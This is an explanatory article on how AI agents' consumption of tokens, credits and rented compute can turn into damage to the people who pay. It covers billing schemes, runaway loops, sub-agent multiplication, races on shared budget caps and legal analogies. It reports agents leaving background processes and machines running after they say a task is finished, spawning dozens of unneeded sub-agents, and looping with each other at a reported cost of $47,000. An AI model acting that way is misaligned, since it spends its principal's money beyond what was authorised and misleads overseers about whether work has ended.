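# When an AI agent's spending of credits or compute becomes damage

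## What does an AI agent use up, and who pays for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task in many steps, calling models and software tools without a human approving each step. Every step uses something that costs money or is in limited supply, such as computation on a model provider's hardware, a web search, or time on a rented machine. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, pays for this. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to stop. Most runs cost cents or a few dollars. Some cost far more than the principal expected, which raises the question of whether the agent merely used the resource or did damage by using it.

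### One run, itemised

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent sends the instruction and some of the program's files to a language model. The model returns a command, perhaps to run the program's tests. Software around the model carries out the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which returns the next command. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or something else ends the run.

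At each exchange, the provider counts tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Input tokens are everything the model reads: the instruction, the files and the results of earlier commands. Output tokens are everything it writes, including its reasoning and its commands. Output costs roughly five times as much per token because, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains, writing a token occupies the hardware for much longer than reading one. The model writes one token at a time, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model.

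A worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing* shows what this comes to. An agent works for an hour on a coding task with the model Claude Opus 5.5, reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. At the prices of late 2026 ($4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens) the principal pays:

| Item | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | $0.20 | $0.048 |
| Output tokens | $0.30 | $0.30 |
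| One hour of session time | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| Total | $0.58 | $0.428 |

With caching, the provider keeps the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges a fraction of the normal price, a twentieth for this model, when the agent sends that part again. The right-hand column assumes that 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from the cache. The share can be higher in real coding runs. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found that 96.3% of the input came from the cache, and that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal cautions that the split depends on the provider's prices and on how well the cache works.

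The choice of model affects the cost more than any of this. At Anthropic's prices, the same 65,000 tokens without caching would cost a little over one cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, and $1.00 with Claude Fable 5.2, eighty times as much.

Tools add their own charges. A web search costs one cent, and its results then count as input tokens for the rest of the conversation. Fetching a page has no fee, but the page's text also counts as input tokens. A long research paper can add about 125,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents on Opus 5.5, nearly as much as the whole session in the table.

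The person who starts an AI agent's run often doesn't pay for it. When a company's developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a cloud provider, the provider charges the company's account for the tokens, and a developer may never see the bill.

### What it means to run out

How the principal has arranged to pay decides what there is to exhaust.

Under metered billing, the provider charges for each unit of use. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace pay this way, by monthly invoice in arrears, so they have no prepaid balance to run out. The agent can keep spending until it finishes, someone stops it, or it reaches a limit that the provider or the principal has set. The principal loses money and, unless someone watches the usage display, learns how much only when the invoice arrives.

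Prepaid credits limit an agent's spending, but not strictly. OpenAI puts new customers of its API (the interface through which other software calls its models) on prepaid billing, with a minimum purchase of $5. When the credits run out, requests fail with a billing error for every program drawing on the account, not only the agent that emptied it. But OpenAI turns on automatic reloading by default during set-up, so unless the customer switches it off, an empty balance leads to a new charge on the customer's card. Customers can set a monthly limit on these automatic purchases, though manual purchases do not count towards it. Access may also continue for a while after the credits run out. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff, because use during the delay can push it below zero, and OpenAI then deducts the difference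 from the next purchase. Unused credits expire after a year, without a refund.

A subscription, by contrast, has a fixed price and gives the principal a quota, a set amount of use in a given period. On Anthropic's plans for teams and companies, each member has an allowance that refills on a rolling five-hour window and a weekly one. Claude Code and ordinary chat with Claude both draw on it. An agent that uses up the allowance costs the principal nothing extra, and Anthropic does not meter this use in dollars, but the member can use neither Claude Code nor chat until the allowance refills. Coding agents can use it up quickly, since a single debugging session can consume more than a day of chat does. Many of Anthropic's plans also offer usage credits. If these are switched on, work can continue past the allowance, and Anthropic meters and bills the extra use.

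Several people or programs may also share one quota. Anthropic sets its API limits per organisation, and the organisation can set lower limits for individual workspaces. In an example from Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation that may use 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, so that the others always have at least 10,000 left. Without such a limit, one busy agent can use the whole quota, and the people who have to wait may have nothing to do with its task.

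The limit in that example is a rate limit, a ceiling on use per minute or per hour that refills by itself. An agent that reaches one usually has to wait only a short time. A rate limit restricts how fast an agent can spend but does little to restrict how much it can spend in total. On Anthropic's entry-level tier, an organisation may send Opus 5.5 two million uncached input tokens a minute and receive 400,000 output tokens. Agents working at that rate would spend $16 a minute and reach the tier's monthly spending ceiling of $500 in about half an hour. On the highest standard tier, they would spend $80 a minute and reach the $200,000 ceiling in a little under two days.

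Software can mistake a monthly ceiling for a rate limit. When an organisation reaches its monthly ceiling, Anthropic's servers return the same type of error as for a rate limit, but without the usual number of seconds to wait before retrying. An agent that treats the error as a rate limit will wait and retry, and every retry will fail until the next month begins or the organisation obtains a higher ceiling.

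Providers charge for rented machines by time. The eight cents in the example session paid for one hour of running time. Anthropic measures that time to the millisecond and doesn't count time the agent spends waiting for a person to answer. Its separate code execution service bills for at least five minutes at a time and, if the request includes files, bills even if the agent never runs any code. Each organisation gets 1,550 free hours of this service a month, then pays five cents an hour. A machine that an agent rents directly from a cloud provider typically costs money from when it starts until someone shuts it down, even when idle, so charges can continue after the agent's run has ended.

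### Caps and alerts

A cap stops spending at a set limit, while an alert only sends a warning, and spending continues unless somebody acts on it. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a cap: once a workspace reaches its monthly limit, the company rejects further requests until the next billing period starts or the customer raises the limit.

It takes some care to tell a spending report from a spending limit. Anthropic gives administrators of its business plans a daily updated report of estimated spending per person, but the report doesn't stop spending, so administrators have to set limits separately. Limits can also have gaps. An organisation on the Anthropic API can set a spend limit on its default workspace, but that limit may not count or stop some kinds of use, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organisation-wide limit does cover them. A principal who had set only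 the workspace limit could reasonably believe that its agents' spending was capped when it was not.

### What agents normally cost

The best recent figures for single runs come from Smékal, who measured one model, Kimi K3, on five programming tasks at different settings for thinking effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A run cost $0.117 on average at the lowest setting and $0.561 at the highest. These are geometric means, which a few very expensive runs raise less than they would ordinary averages, so the ordinary averages would be somewhat higher. Five tasks is a small sample, and the model solved four of them nearly every time.

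Anthropic puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day, which covers many runs, and $150 to $250 per month. For 90% of users, the cost stays below $30 per active day. Several agents working as a team cost more because each keeps its own copy of the context. Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times the tokens of a standard session when its members plan before acting.

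Spending across whole companies is far more uneven. The usual source is Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and bill payments, so it can see what its clients pay AI vendors. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put monthly spending per employee at about $7,450 for the top 1% of firms, $611 for the top 10% and about $11 for the median firm. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) gives October figures of $10,200, $801 and $16.32. Some of the rise at the top occurred because Ramp added vendors to its count and revised the top 1% upwards for all periods, as *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* explains. On the revised basis, these firms had already spent $9,873 in July.

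Ramp's figures also cover more than agents. They include subscriptions to language models and coding agents, API tokens, and rented graphics processors and other cloud infrastructure (TechInformed, 2026). Ramp's clients may not be representative of American businesses, though their median spending is close to that in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026). More than half of the firms surveyed expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $17 a month. The top 10% expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee, or about $233 a month.

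So a $10,000 monthly bill for one employee would be an emergency at the median firm but normal at the firms that use AI most. Even those firms can exceed their budgets. Mint reported that Uber had spent its annual AI budget within four months.

Any dollar figure for a normal run is likely to be out of date within months, because prices are changing too. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported from Ramp's data that the effective price American businesses paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, partly because providers cut prices and partly because customers moved to cheaper models. By Ramp's count, the average fell another 21% in October.

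### Runaway consumption and four tests for damage

Runaway consumption is spending that continues to grow because nothing in the run brings it to a stop. The term describes how a run behaves and leaves open whether the principal has suffered damage. Four tests offer an answer:

- By the expected-cost test, spending is damage when it far exceeds what such a task normally costs.
- By the budget test, spending is damage when it exceeds what the principal budgeted or permitted.
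- By the other-work test, spending is damage when it prevents or delays other work that needed the same resource.
- By the progress test, spending is damage when it continues after further spending has stopped being worth its price.

The tests can give different results for the same run. For example, an agent might spend $40 on a kind of repair that usually costs 60 cents. Its principal has set a cap of $100, nobody else is using the account, and the agent is making steady progress on fixing a fault that is costing the principal thousands of dollars. This agent does damage by the expected-cost test but not by the other three.

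## How does an agent's spending run away?

Whether the model ever signals that it has finished depends on the model and its input so far. Developers usually add a limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as a maximum number of turns (exchanges with the model), a time limit or a cap on spending. Spending can run away when the model keeps outputting requests that no limit covers.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can repeatedly call a model, a tool or another agent without a firm limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 of them by hand, across 47 projects. Most popular frameworks for building agents offer a limit on turns, but some developers leave it out, switch it off or put it where it doesn't cover the loop.

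One confirmed case is in a project called Bisheng, where a function sends the conversation to a model. If the model's reply contains a web search request, the function adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. It returns only when a reply contains no search request. The code has a break statement, but it ends only a smaller loop inside the main one, and there is no limit on the number of searches or the time they take. Presumably the model stops requesting searches by itself nearly every time, which may be why nobody noticed the problem.

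The 68 loops are faults in code, and Hou and colleagues don't claim that each one has cost somebody money. The count doesn't measure how often agents run away, because the search covered only loops visible in the code and left out agents that repeat themselves for reasons that appear only at run time. Hou and colleagues also warn that attackers can prolong such runs on purpose.

### Errors that never clear and searches that never finish

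Retrying is a sensible response to a temporary error. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average, or two if p is one half. But if the agent has the wrong password, or the file it needs no longer exists, p is zero and retrying will never work.

A retry may cost almost nothing when ordinary software repeats a rejected request. But if the model reads the error message and writes a new command, the principal pays for another model call, whose input includes the whole conversation up to that point.

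Permanent errors seem to be common in the tools that agents use. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected 57,240 discussions from the public code repositories of tools that work with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of the failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they would recur until somebody fixed the cause, and under 1% were transient. The true share of permanent failures is probably lower, because people are less likely to report faults that go away on their own.

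The same researchers then made agents' tools fail in these proportions across 450 runs. Most runs still ended, 95.6% with the smaller of two models and 91.1% with the larger, but usually with a bad answer. Scores for completing the task averaged 3.23 out of 10, compared with 8.08 in runs without faults. Each run was limited to 50 minutes and 25 to 40 rounds, depending on the framework, and some of the unfinished runs may have been loops that these limits cut off. Both models were open and of modest size, so these rates may not carry over to the strongest agents.

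An agent can keep searching without any error occurring, because failing to find a document doesn't prove that it doesn't exist, and there is always another query to try. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes early research agents that searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist, and others that kept searching when they already had enough. Anthropic responded by writing rules of thumb into the agents' instructions, such as three to ten tool calls for finding a simple fact. Such rules influence the model's decision to stop but don't force it to stop. Anthropic was describing its own product and gives no figure for how often the excessive searching happened.

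### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

A run that goes on ten times too long usually costs far more than ten times as much, because later turns cost more than earlier ones. A language model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the software typically resends the entire conversation at every turn.

Suppose that each turn adds k tokens to the conversation. The model reads k tokens at the first turn, 2k at the second and nk at turn n. Over the whole run it reads

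k + 2k + 3k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens, a derivation that Dadhich (2026), in *Agentic Context Management*, also gives. For large n, this is close to half of k times n squared, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The table works it out for k = 2,000 at the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, leaving out the cost of output:

| Turns | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
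|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $0.89 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | $1,002.00 | $53.90 |
| Increase | 98 times | 98 times | 61 times |

The last column assumes that caching works perfectly, so that the principal pays full price for the 2,000 new tokens at each turn and a twentieth of that price for everything the model has read before. This makes the long run about nineteen times cheaper, but the model still reads 250.5 million tokens. The cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns, while the cost of new tokens grows in proportion to the number of turns. Even at a twentieth of the price, rereading costs more than the new tokens once a run passes 41 turns. The longer the run, the more nearly its total cost grows with the square of the number of turns, as it would without caching.

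Caching doesn't always work this well. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that up to 99% of input came from the cache in some agent applications, but 1% or less in those that rearrange or replace the context at each turn, as some research agents do. Even when caching works, rereading can account for most of the cost. A survey by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, cites one set of measurements in which cached text made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost. Output was the largest cost in Smékal's coding runs, so the share spent on rereading varies with the work.

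The quadratic growth ends when the text fills the model's context window, the maximum amount it can read in one call. The last call of the 500-turn run would need a window of a million tokens. Once the window is full, the software has to drop or summarise some of the text, and each turn from then on costs about the same. The total then grows linearly, which is slower, but every turn is at or near the highest price of the run, and the total keeps rising for as long as the agent runs.

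Software can also shorten the history before the window fills up. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of steps in which each step needs only the result of the one before. If the software sends just that result, total input grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it sends the full history, total input grows with the square of that number. So the quadratic growth comes from the way the software is built, at least for tasks of this kind. In most real tasks, though, nobody knows in advance which earlier details will matter. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a compromise that replaces the full history with a short record of each step. The records still accumulate, so growth is still quadratic, but with a much smaller k.

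Summarising an agent's context can also cause problems. Dadhich, whose company sells software for managing context, cites a case in which compressing 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was worse than giving the model no context. The summarising can also get stuck in a loop. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of overspending by agents, lists two reports of this from Claude Code users, one of whom had spent $235 in four days.

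### Agents that start or answer other agents

Many agents can also run up costs by handing parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own conversation and charges. If sub-agents are allowed to start their own sub-agents, the number multiplies at each level. With three per agent and five levels below the first, the total is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 agents. They can all work at the same time, so the money may be spent before anyone checks. Limiting the number of turns per agent doesn't help much, because each of the 364 can stay within the limit.

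Anthropic's early research agents sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. If each of those had started 50 more, there would have been another 2,500. Anthropic now tells the lead agent roughly how many sub-agents to use: none for a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Such a system is expensive even when it works as intended. Anthropic estimated that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

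Agents that exchange messages can keep each other running without any delegation. If two agents each start a run when they receive a message and end it by replying, every reply starts another run. Each run is short and finishes properly, so a limit on run length never takes effect. Only a limit on the whole exchange would stop the loop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents deployed with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that the agents were prone to conversational loops that used up resources. One reported loop between two agents cost $47,000.

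### Machines and programs left running

Some spending continues without any further decision by the model, because an agent can leave rented machines or background programs running. *Agents of Chaos* reports that agents readily responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them, so tasks that should have taken minutes ran indefinitely.

A rented machine that an agent leaves running adds cost at a constant rate. At $2 an hour, it costs $48 a day and $1,440 in thirty days. That is slower than the growth in cost from a multiplying team of sub-agents, but limits on tokens and turns don't stop it. It is also easy to miss, because the agent has reported that the task is finished and the principal has no reason to keep watching.

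An agent can also write a program that overspends after the agent has finished its work. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, a user described a web application that an agent had built for them in June 2026. The application called a paid model inside a loop whose exit condition was never met. The user ran the code as supplied and got a very high bill, though the post doesn't give the amount. This is one customer's account in a refund request, so it is weak evidence about Google's product. It does show that an agent's own token use can look normal while the program it wrote runs up a bill, whether or not that bill counts as damage.

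### How spending gets past a limit

A spending cap should limit all of these mechanisms if it covers the resource being spent, but it can still fail when several agents share the cap.

Suppose two sub-agents share a balance of $10. The first checks the balance and starts a job that will cost $8. Before the system records that cost, the second checks, still sees $10 and starts its own $8 job. Both agents followed the rule of checking before spending, but together they spend $16. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which operation happens first.

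The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money from it. Once the first agent reserves $8, the second finds only $2 left, and the system refuses its job. Another remedy is to divide the balance in advance, but with $5 each, neither agent could start an $8 job, even though there was enough money for one.

Khan tested this with three sub-agents and a real model. The shared cap was $0.0006 and each call cost $0.00023, so the cap had room for only two calls. Without a lock, all three sub-agents made their calls in each of 30 runs, spending $0.00069 per run. With a lock, none of the 30 runs exceeded the cap, but only one sub-agent got through in each because the system reserved more for a call than it ended up costing. When Khan divided the cap into three equal shares, each share was too small for a sub-agent to start. With a $0.001 cap divided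 the same way, all three finished within the cap.

Khan had set the model's randomness to zero, so the runs were nearly identical and, as he points out, the contrast of 30 out of 30 with 0 out of 30 is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. The experiment shows that the race happens under these conditions and that a lock prevents it, but not how often real agents overspend this way. The overspend was also small, at 15% of the cap. It could be much larger with more sub-agents or more expensive jobs, but a race on its own doesn't make spending grow forever, because the next check will fail once the system has recorded the costs.

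A single agent can overshoot a limit too, if the limit measures the wrong thing or acts too late. In another of Khan's experiments, an agent went through a retry loop with a budget of two cents. Khan tried five existing kinds of control, 30 times each, and all five overshot the budget every time. Three counted turns or steps, which is a poor measure of spending when some turns cost much more than others. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they let through the call that broke the budget. Khan's own software never overshot. It reserves the highest likely cost before a call and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it.

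Khan's own product won this test, which is a reason for suspicion, but Khan also reports that a four-line counter using the same cost estimates did just as well for a single agent. The advantage therefore comes from reserving money before the call, which anyone can copy. The default estimates set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so the system may refuse work that the principal could afford. The system also relies on the provider's reports of what each call used. When Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap.

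### What users and developers report

Khan's catalogue is the broadest collection of evidence on which of these mechanisms occur in practice. It draws on GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults. Khan chose 21 agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars (a mark of users' interest) and either a setting for limiting cost or tokens or a report of overspending. He searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", examined 167 candidates and kept 110. Each report he kept gave a loss or a measured increase in tokens, described a specific mechanism, or included an acknowledgement of the problem from the project's maintainers.

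Of the 110 entries, 63 are confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47 are supporting entries: 28 in which maintainers acknowledged that their software lacked a working limit, 14 requests for such a limit and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 into eight groups by mechanism:

| Group | Entries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
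| Retry loops | 27 | The agent repeats a step that keeps failing |
| Cost visibility | 22 | Users can't see what they are spending, or see a wrong figure |
| Context growth | 13 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
| Storage | 13 | Storing data multiplies the cost |
| Missing budget | 12 | The framework has no working limit on spending |
| Delegation | 11 | Sub-agents multiply, or overspend a shared budget |
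| Ignored settings | 6 | Software silently drops options that the developer set |
| Images and other media | 6 | A file turns into an enormous number of tokens |

Retry loops are the largest group, but they make up only about a quarter of the entries. Another 34 entries, grouped under cost visibility and missing budgets, are about principals who couldn't see the spending or had no means of stopping it, rather than about why it grew. Spending can also run away without a long conversation. One image that software had converted to text came to about 254,000 tokens, and a single call in another case used up to two million.

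The losses are mostly modest. The largest in the catalogue, reported by one user, is about $2,150 and dominates the total. Developers often fixed faults quickly, sometimes on the same day, but Khan found no case in which they had fixed one before at least one user had lost money.

Khan says his catalogue shows that overruns recur, not how common they are. He selected projects and reports partly because something had gone wrong in them, and the catalogue mostly leaves out agents whose developers don't publish their code or fault reports.

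The counts in the table are also less certain than they look. A second person classified the entries independently, and Khan measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.84, which is high, for the type of entry, such as a fault or a feature request, but 0.44, which is moderate, for the eight groups. Many incidents fit more than one group. For example, a retry loop makes the conversation longer, and a setting that software ignores may be the one that limits retries. The paper also contradicts itself by reporting the 0.44 and then stating, a few sentences later, that no second person had checked the groups. Khan is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, so an error like this is perhaps more likely to go uncorrected.

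Khan tried to check whether his choice of projects had produced the result. He chose 20 agent projects by popularity alone, went through 186 of their reports and found 63 possible cases (by coincidence, the same number as before) in 12 of the projects. The main mechanisms appeared again. This time he classified all the cases himself, and for most of the 63 he had read only the title and the first comment.

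## Why is using up a resource not damage in itself?

Landlords normally can't charge a tenant for a carpet that has worn thin over a five-year tenancy, because a tenancy allows ordinary wear and tear. They can charge for a burn or a missing carpet. The rule compares what the tenant leaves with what would remain after five years of normal use.

When an AI agent spends credits, it returns nothing whose condition the owner can compare with how it was before. The credits are gone whether the agent fixes a bug in four turns or repeats a failing command all night. The remaining credits show no wear either, since each buys as much as before. If damage meant that the owner no longer has something, every run would do damage, including the best one. So the wear-and-tear rule doesn't apply unchanged, and the difference between use and damage has to depend on something other than the resource's condition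 afterwards.

### Things that disappear when used

Civil law, the legal tradition that goes back to Rome and that Louisiana follows, has separate rules for things that are used up when people use them. Article 536 of the Louisiana Civil Code, *Consumable things* (1976), defines consumables as things that nobody can use without expending them or changing their substance, such as money, harvested crops, stocks of merchandise, food and drink. Article 537, *Nonconsumable things* (1976), covers things that keep their substance when used, such as land, houses, furniture and vehicles, even though time and use may wear them down.

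Prepaid credits aren't on either list, but they are like money, because using them means giving them up. A rented machine is harder to classify. Running a program on it barely changes the hardware, which suggests that it is a nonconsumable. But the principal pays for the machine's time, and an hour is gone once it has passed, whether or not anyone used it.

The distinction determines what a borrower must return. Article 2891, *Loan for use; definition* (2004), limits loans for use to nonconsumables, and the borrower returns the thing itself. In a loan for consumption, under article 2904, *Loan for consumption; definition* (2004), the borrower returns an equal amount of the same kind and quality. A neighbour who borrows a ladder must bring back that ladder, while one who borrows flour can bake with it and bring back other flour. Article 2905, *Ownership and risk of loss of the thing lent*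 (2004), makes the borrower of the flour its owner, so she bears the loss if it gets wet before she bakes.

The same distinction applies in usufruct, the right to use someone else's property for a time and keep what it yields. Article 539, *Usufruct of nonconsumable things* (1976), requires the holder to preserve the things' substance, use them as "a prudent administrator" would and hand them over when the usufruct ends. Article 538, *Usufruct of consumable things* (1976), makes the holder the owner of the things, free to use them up or sell them. When the usufruct ends, the holder must either pay what the things were worth when it began or deliver things of the same quantity and quality.

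| Arrangement | What the holder may do | What the owner gets at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Loan for use | Use the thing | The thing itself |
| Loan for consumption | Use it up | An equal amount of the same kind and quality |
| Usufruct of nonconsumables | Use the thing with care | The thing itself, with its substance preserved |
| Usufruct of consumables | Use it up or sell it | Its starting value, or the same quantity and quality |
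| Agent spending its principal's credits | Use them up on the task | Whatever work the agent has done |

Article 538 contains no duty of care, and it hardly needs one. Someone who burns borrowed firewood in an empty house must replace the same amount as someone who burns it to keep a family warm, so the lender has little reason to mind how the wood was used.

A principal has good reason to mind when an agent uses up credits or compute, because the agent has borrowed nothing, owns nothing and can't replace what it has used. But the agent spends the credits for the principal's purposes, whereas a borrower or usufructuary normally acts for their own benefit. Even if an agent could repay, a general duty to do so would make no sense. If it had spent credits repairing a program, for example, a full refund would give the principal the repair for free. The agent is more like an employee with a company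 card, where the question is what the employer authorised, and agency law deals with that.

Someone else, such as the agent's developer or the model provider, might owe the principal money. The user whose Google-built application ran up a large bill asked for a refund on roughly this ground. But that is a question of who should bear the damage, which arises only if there was damage.

A combination of the two sets of rules seems to carry over to an AI agent. Under the rules on consumables, the agent could use the resource up. It would also have to act as a prudent administrator, as the rules on nonconsumables require, because careful use is the owner's only protection when the agent doesn't repay what it uses. This is an analogy and not an application of the code, since the Louisiana articles above don't combine the rules this way.

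### The doctrine of waste

The common law, the legal tradition of England and most American states, has a doctrine called waste. It covers conduct by which the present holder of land unreasonably reduces its value for whoever takes it next. A person who has a house for life and strips out its staircases to sell the wood commits waste against the person who will inherit it.

Under the open mines rule in property law, someone who holds land for life may keep working a mine that was already open when their right began, even until it is empty, but normally may not open a new one. The earlier mining shows that the owner meant the mineral to be dug up and sold. By the same reasoning, a principal who loads an account with credits and connects an agent to it has shown that they mean the credits to be spent, at least on the kind of work the agent was set up for.

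Property can also disappear without anyone committing waste. In *Bond v. Green*, a Louisiana case summarised on LexPlug, two houses held in usufruct had decayed until nothing usable was left. The owners accused the holders of waste and lost on that point, because a usufructuary doesn't have to restore what age has destroyed. LexPlug's summary is not a court record, but the holding fits article 537, which treats natural deterioration as normal.

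The legal concept still doesn't fit a spent credit very well. It protects a later holder from the present one, and a spent credit has no later holder. It also measures harm by the reduced value of something that still exists, whereas a spent credit is gone. The concept is useful for its focus on how the holder behaved, since the fact that a resource is gone doesn't show whether using it was damage.

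### Damage and loss

In everyday English, "damage" can mean breaking something or costing someone money. American computer-crime law separates the two. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. It defines loss as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring what it affected. Loss also includes lost revenue and other costs caused by an interruption of service.

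A large bill alone isn't damage under this definition, because the agent has corrupted no files and every program still runs. That may change when the bill empties a prepaid account, since requests then fail for every program that depends on it, and the definition covers unavailable systems. The damage would then be the outage, which could result from emptying a $5 balance as easily as a $5,000 one. Courts have drawn a similar line in trespass cases about server capacity.

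It is less clear whether a large bill counts as a "loss" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The definition covers "any reasonable cost," which seems broad enough to include one. But the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms to data or systems, and lower courts have since disagreed about how far this restricts claims.

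In January 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the broader view in *Moxie Pest Control (Utah), LLC v. Nielsen*. A pest-control company had paid for a rival's password and copied its sales data. The rival spent more than $5,000, the minimum for such a claim, finding out who had got in and how. The court accepted this as a loss even though no data or system had been harmed, and treated the Supreme Court's remark as a side comment that didn't bind it. It said the cost of investigating how a competitor later used the data wouldn't count, because that would be a business harm. It didn't have to decide whether a bill for computing would count.

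McCarthy, in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm*, calls the decision's definition of loss circular, because a plaintiff can create the required loss by paying for an investigation. He mentions a 2026 case in which 25 hours of a plaintiff's own time were enough to meet the requirement. A similar objection applies to defining damage by an agent only by the resources it uses. Every run uses some credits or compute, so every run would count as damage.

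The dispute over "loss" probably never comes up when the agent is the principal's own. The Act only lets people sue over a loss that results from a violation, and most violations involve access without permission or beyond what was permitted. A principal who gives an agent the key to an account has given it access. In *Van Buren*, a police officer used his own login to search a database in exchange for money, against his department's rules, and the Supreme Court found no violation. The case against an agent that spends too much with a key it was meant to use looks even weaker. The Act also excludes civil suits under it for negligent software design, and a loop without a limit would naturally be described that way.

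One provision comes close to treating computing time as something a person can take. Under it, anyone who accesses a computer without permission, intending to defraud, and obtains anything of value commits a crime. If the only thing obtained is the use of the computer, that use must be worth more than $5,000 in a year. Heavy use can therefore violate this provision even if nothing breaks, but only if the user intended to defraud.

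An expensive and unwanted use of a system may instead be a breach of contract. In *ACI Payments, Inc. v. Conservice, LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, a payment processor sued a bill-paying service for using its platform commercially, which the platform's terms prohibited. The service paid with single-use virtual credit cards, whose fees meant that payments that should have cost the processor cents cost it dollars. The processor estimated the total at over $5 million. The court, which had to take these allegations as true at that stage, let the contract claim go ahead and dismissed the claims for fraud and computer crime. The processor did not claim that its system was broken. If it proved its case, it could recover the extra cost because the service had agreed not to use the platform commercially.

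So a bill can cause serious financial harm without being damage in the technical sense of this Act. The four tests use "damage" more broadly, to mean harm to the principal's interests, which surely include not losing money for nothing. But the Act can't supply a threshold for these tests, because it was written to deal with intruders.

### How lists of AI risks classify overspending

Security specialists also tend to think of overspending in terms of intruders. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, includes overspending in its top ten for applications built on language models. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes an application that lets users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to outages, financial losses, poor service or theft of the model. One variety is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker sends so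 many requests to a pay-per-use service that its operator can't afford the bill.

All six of OWASP's example scenarios begin with an attacker. None involves an honest agent that gets stuck in a loop, though several of the suggested defences, including quotas, timeouts and limits on queued actions, would work on it too. OWASP also classifies the missing limit as the weakness, even if nobody has run up a bill. That is reasonable for a list meant to help developers fix software, but it doesn't help much with judging a particular run, because OWASP doesn't define "excessive".

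Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, count honest mistakes as damage. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and "financial damage through uncontrolled token consumption" is one of the seven risks they list. It doesn't directly involve system security, but they consider it just as serious for individuals and small firms. Their main example is a query that should have taken a few hundred tokens but took millions, at a cost of several hundred dollars, because the model kept refetching a whole file. They give no source for the example, and the cost seems high for millions of tokens, since $300 buys 75 million at the Opus 5.5 input price. They call the result damage partly because it was far above normal and partly because such costs exceed budgets, but they don't say which of the two matters.

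*AgentDoG* (2026), a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, has the most detailed classification. It labels each problem by where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. Overspending appears among both the failures and the harms. "Inefficient or Wasteful Execution" is a failure in which the agent completes the task correctly but uses far too much time, computation or money. Among the harms, "Financial & Economic Harm" covers direct and indirect monetary loss, and "Functional & Opportunity Harm" covers wasted resources and missed opportunities that no other category captures.

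An agent's wastefulness is distinct from the harm it causes, because the same behaviour can have different consequences under different payment plans. Suppose an agent rereads an enormous file a hundred times. Under metered billing, the principal loses money. Under a subscription, the bill stays the same, but the principal may have no allowance left for the afternoon's work. If the allowance refills before anyone needs it, the agent has still been wasteful, but it is hard to say what harm it did.

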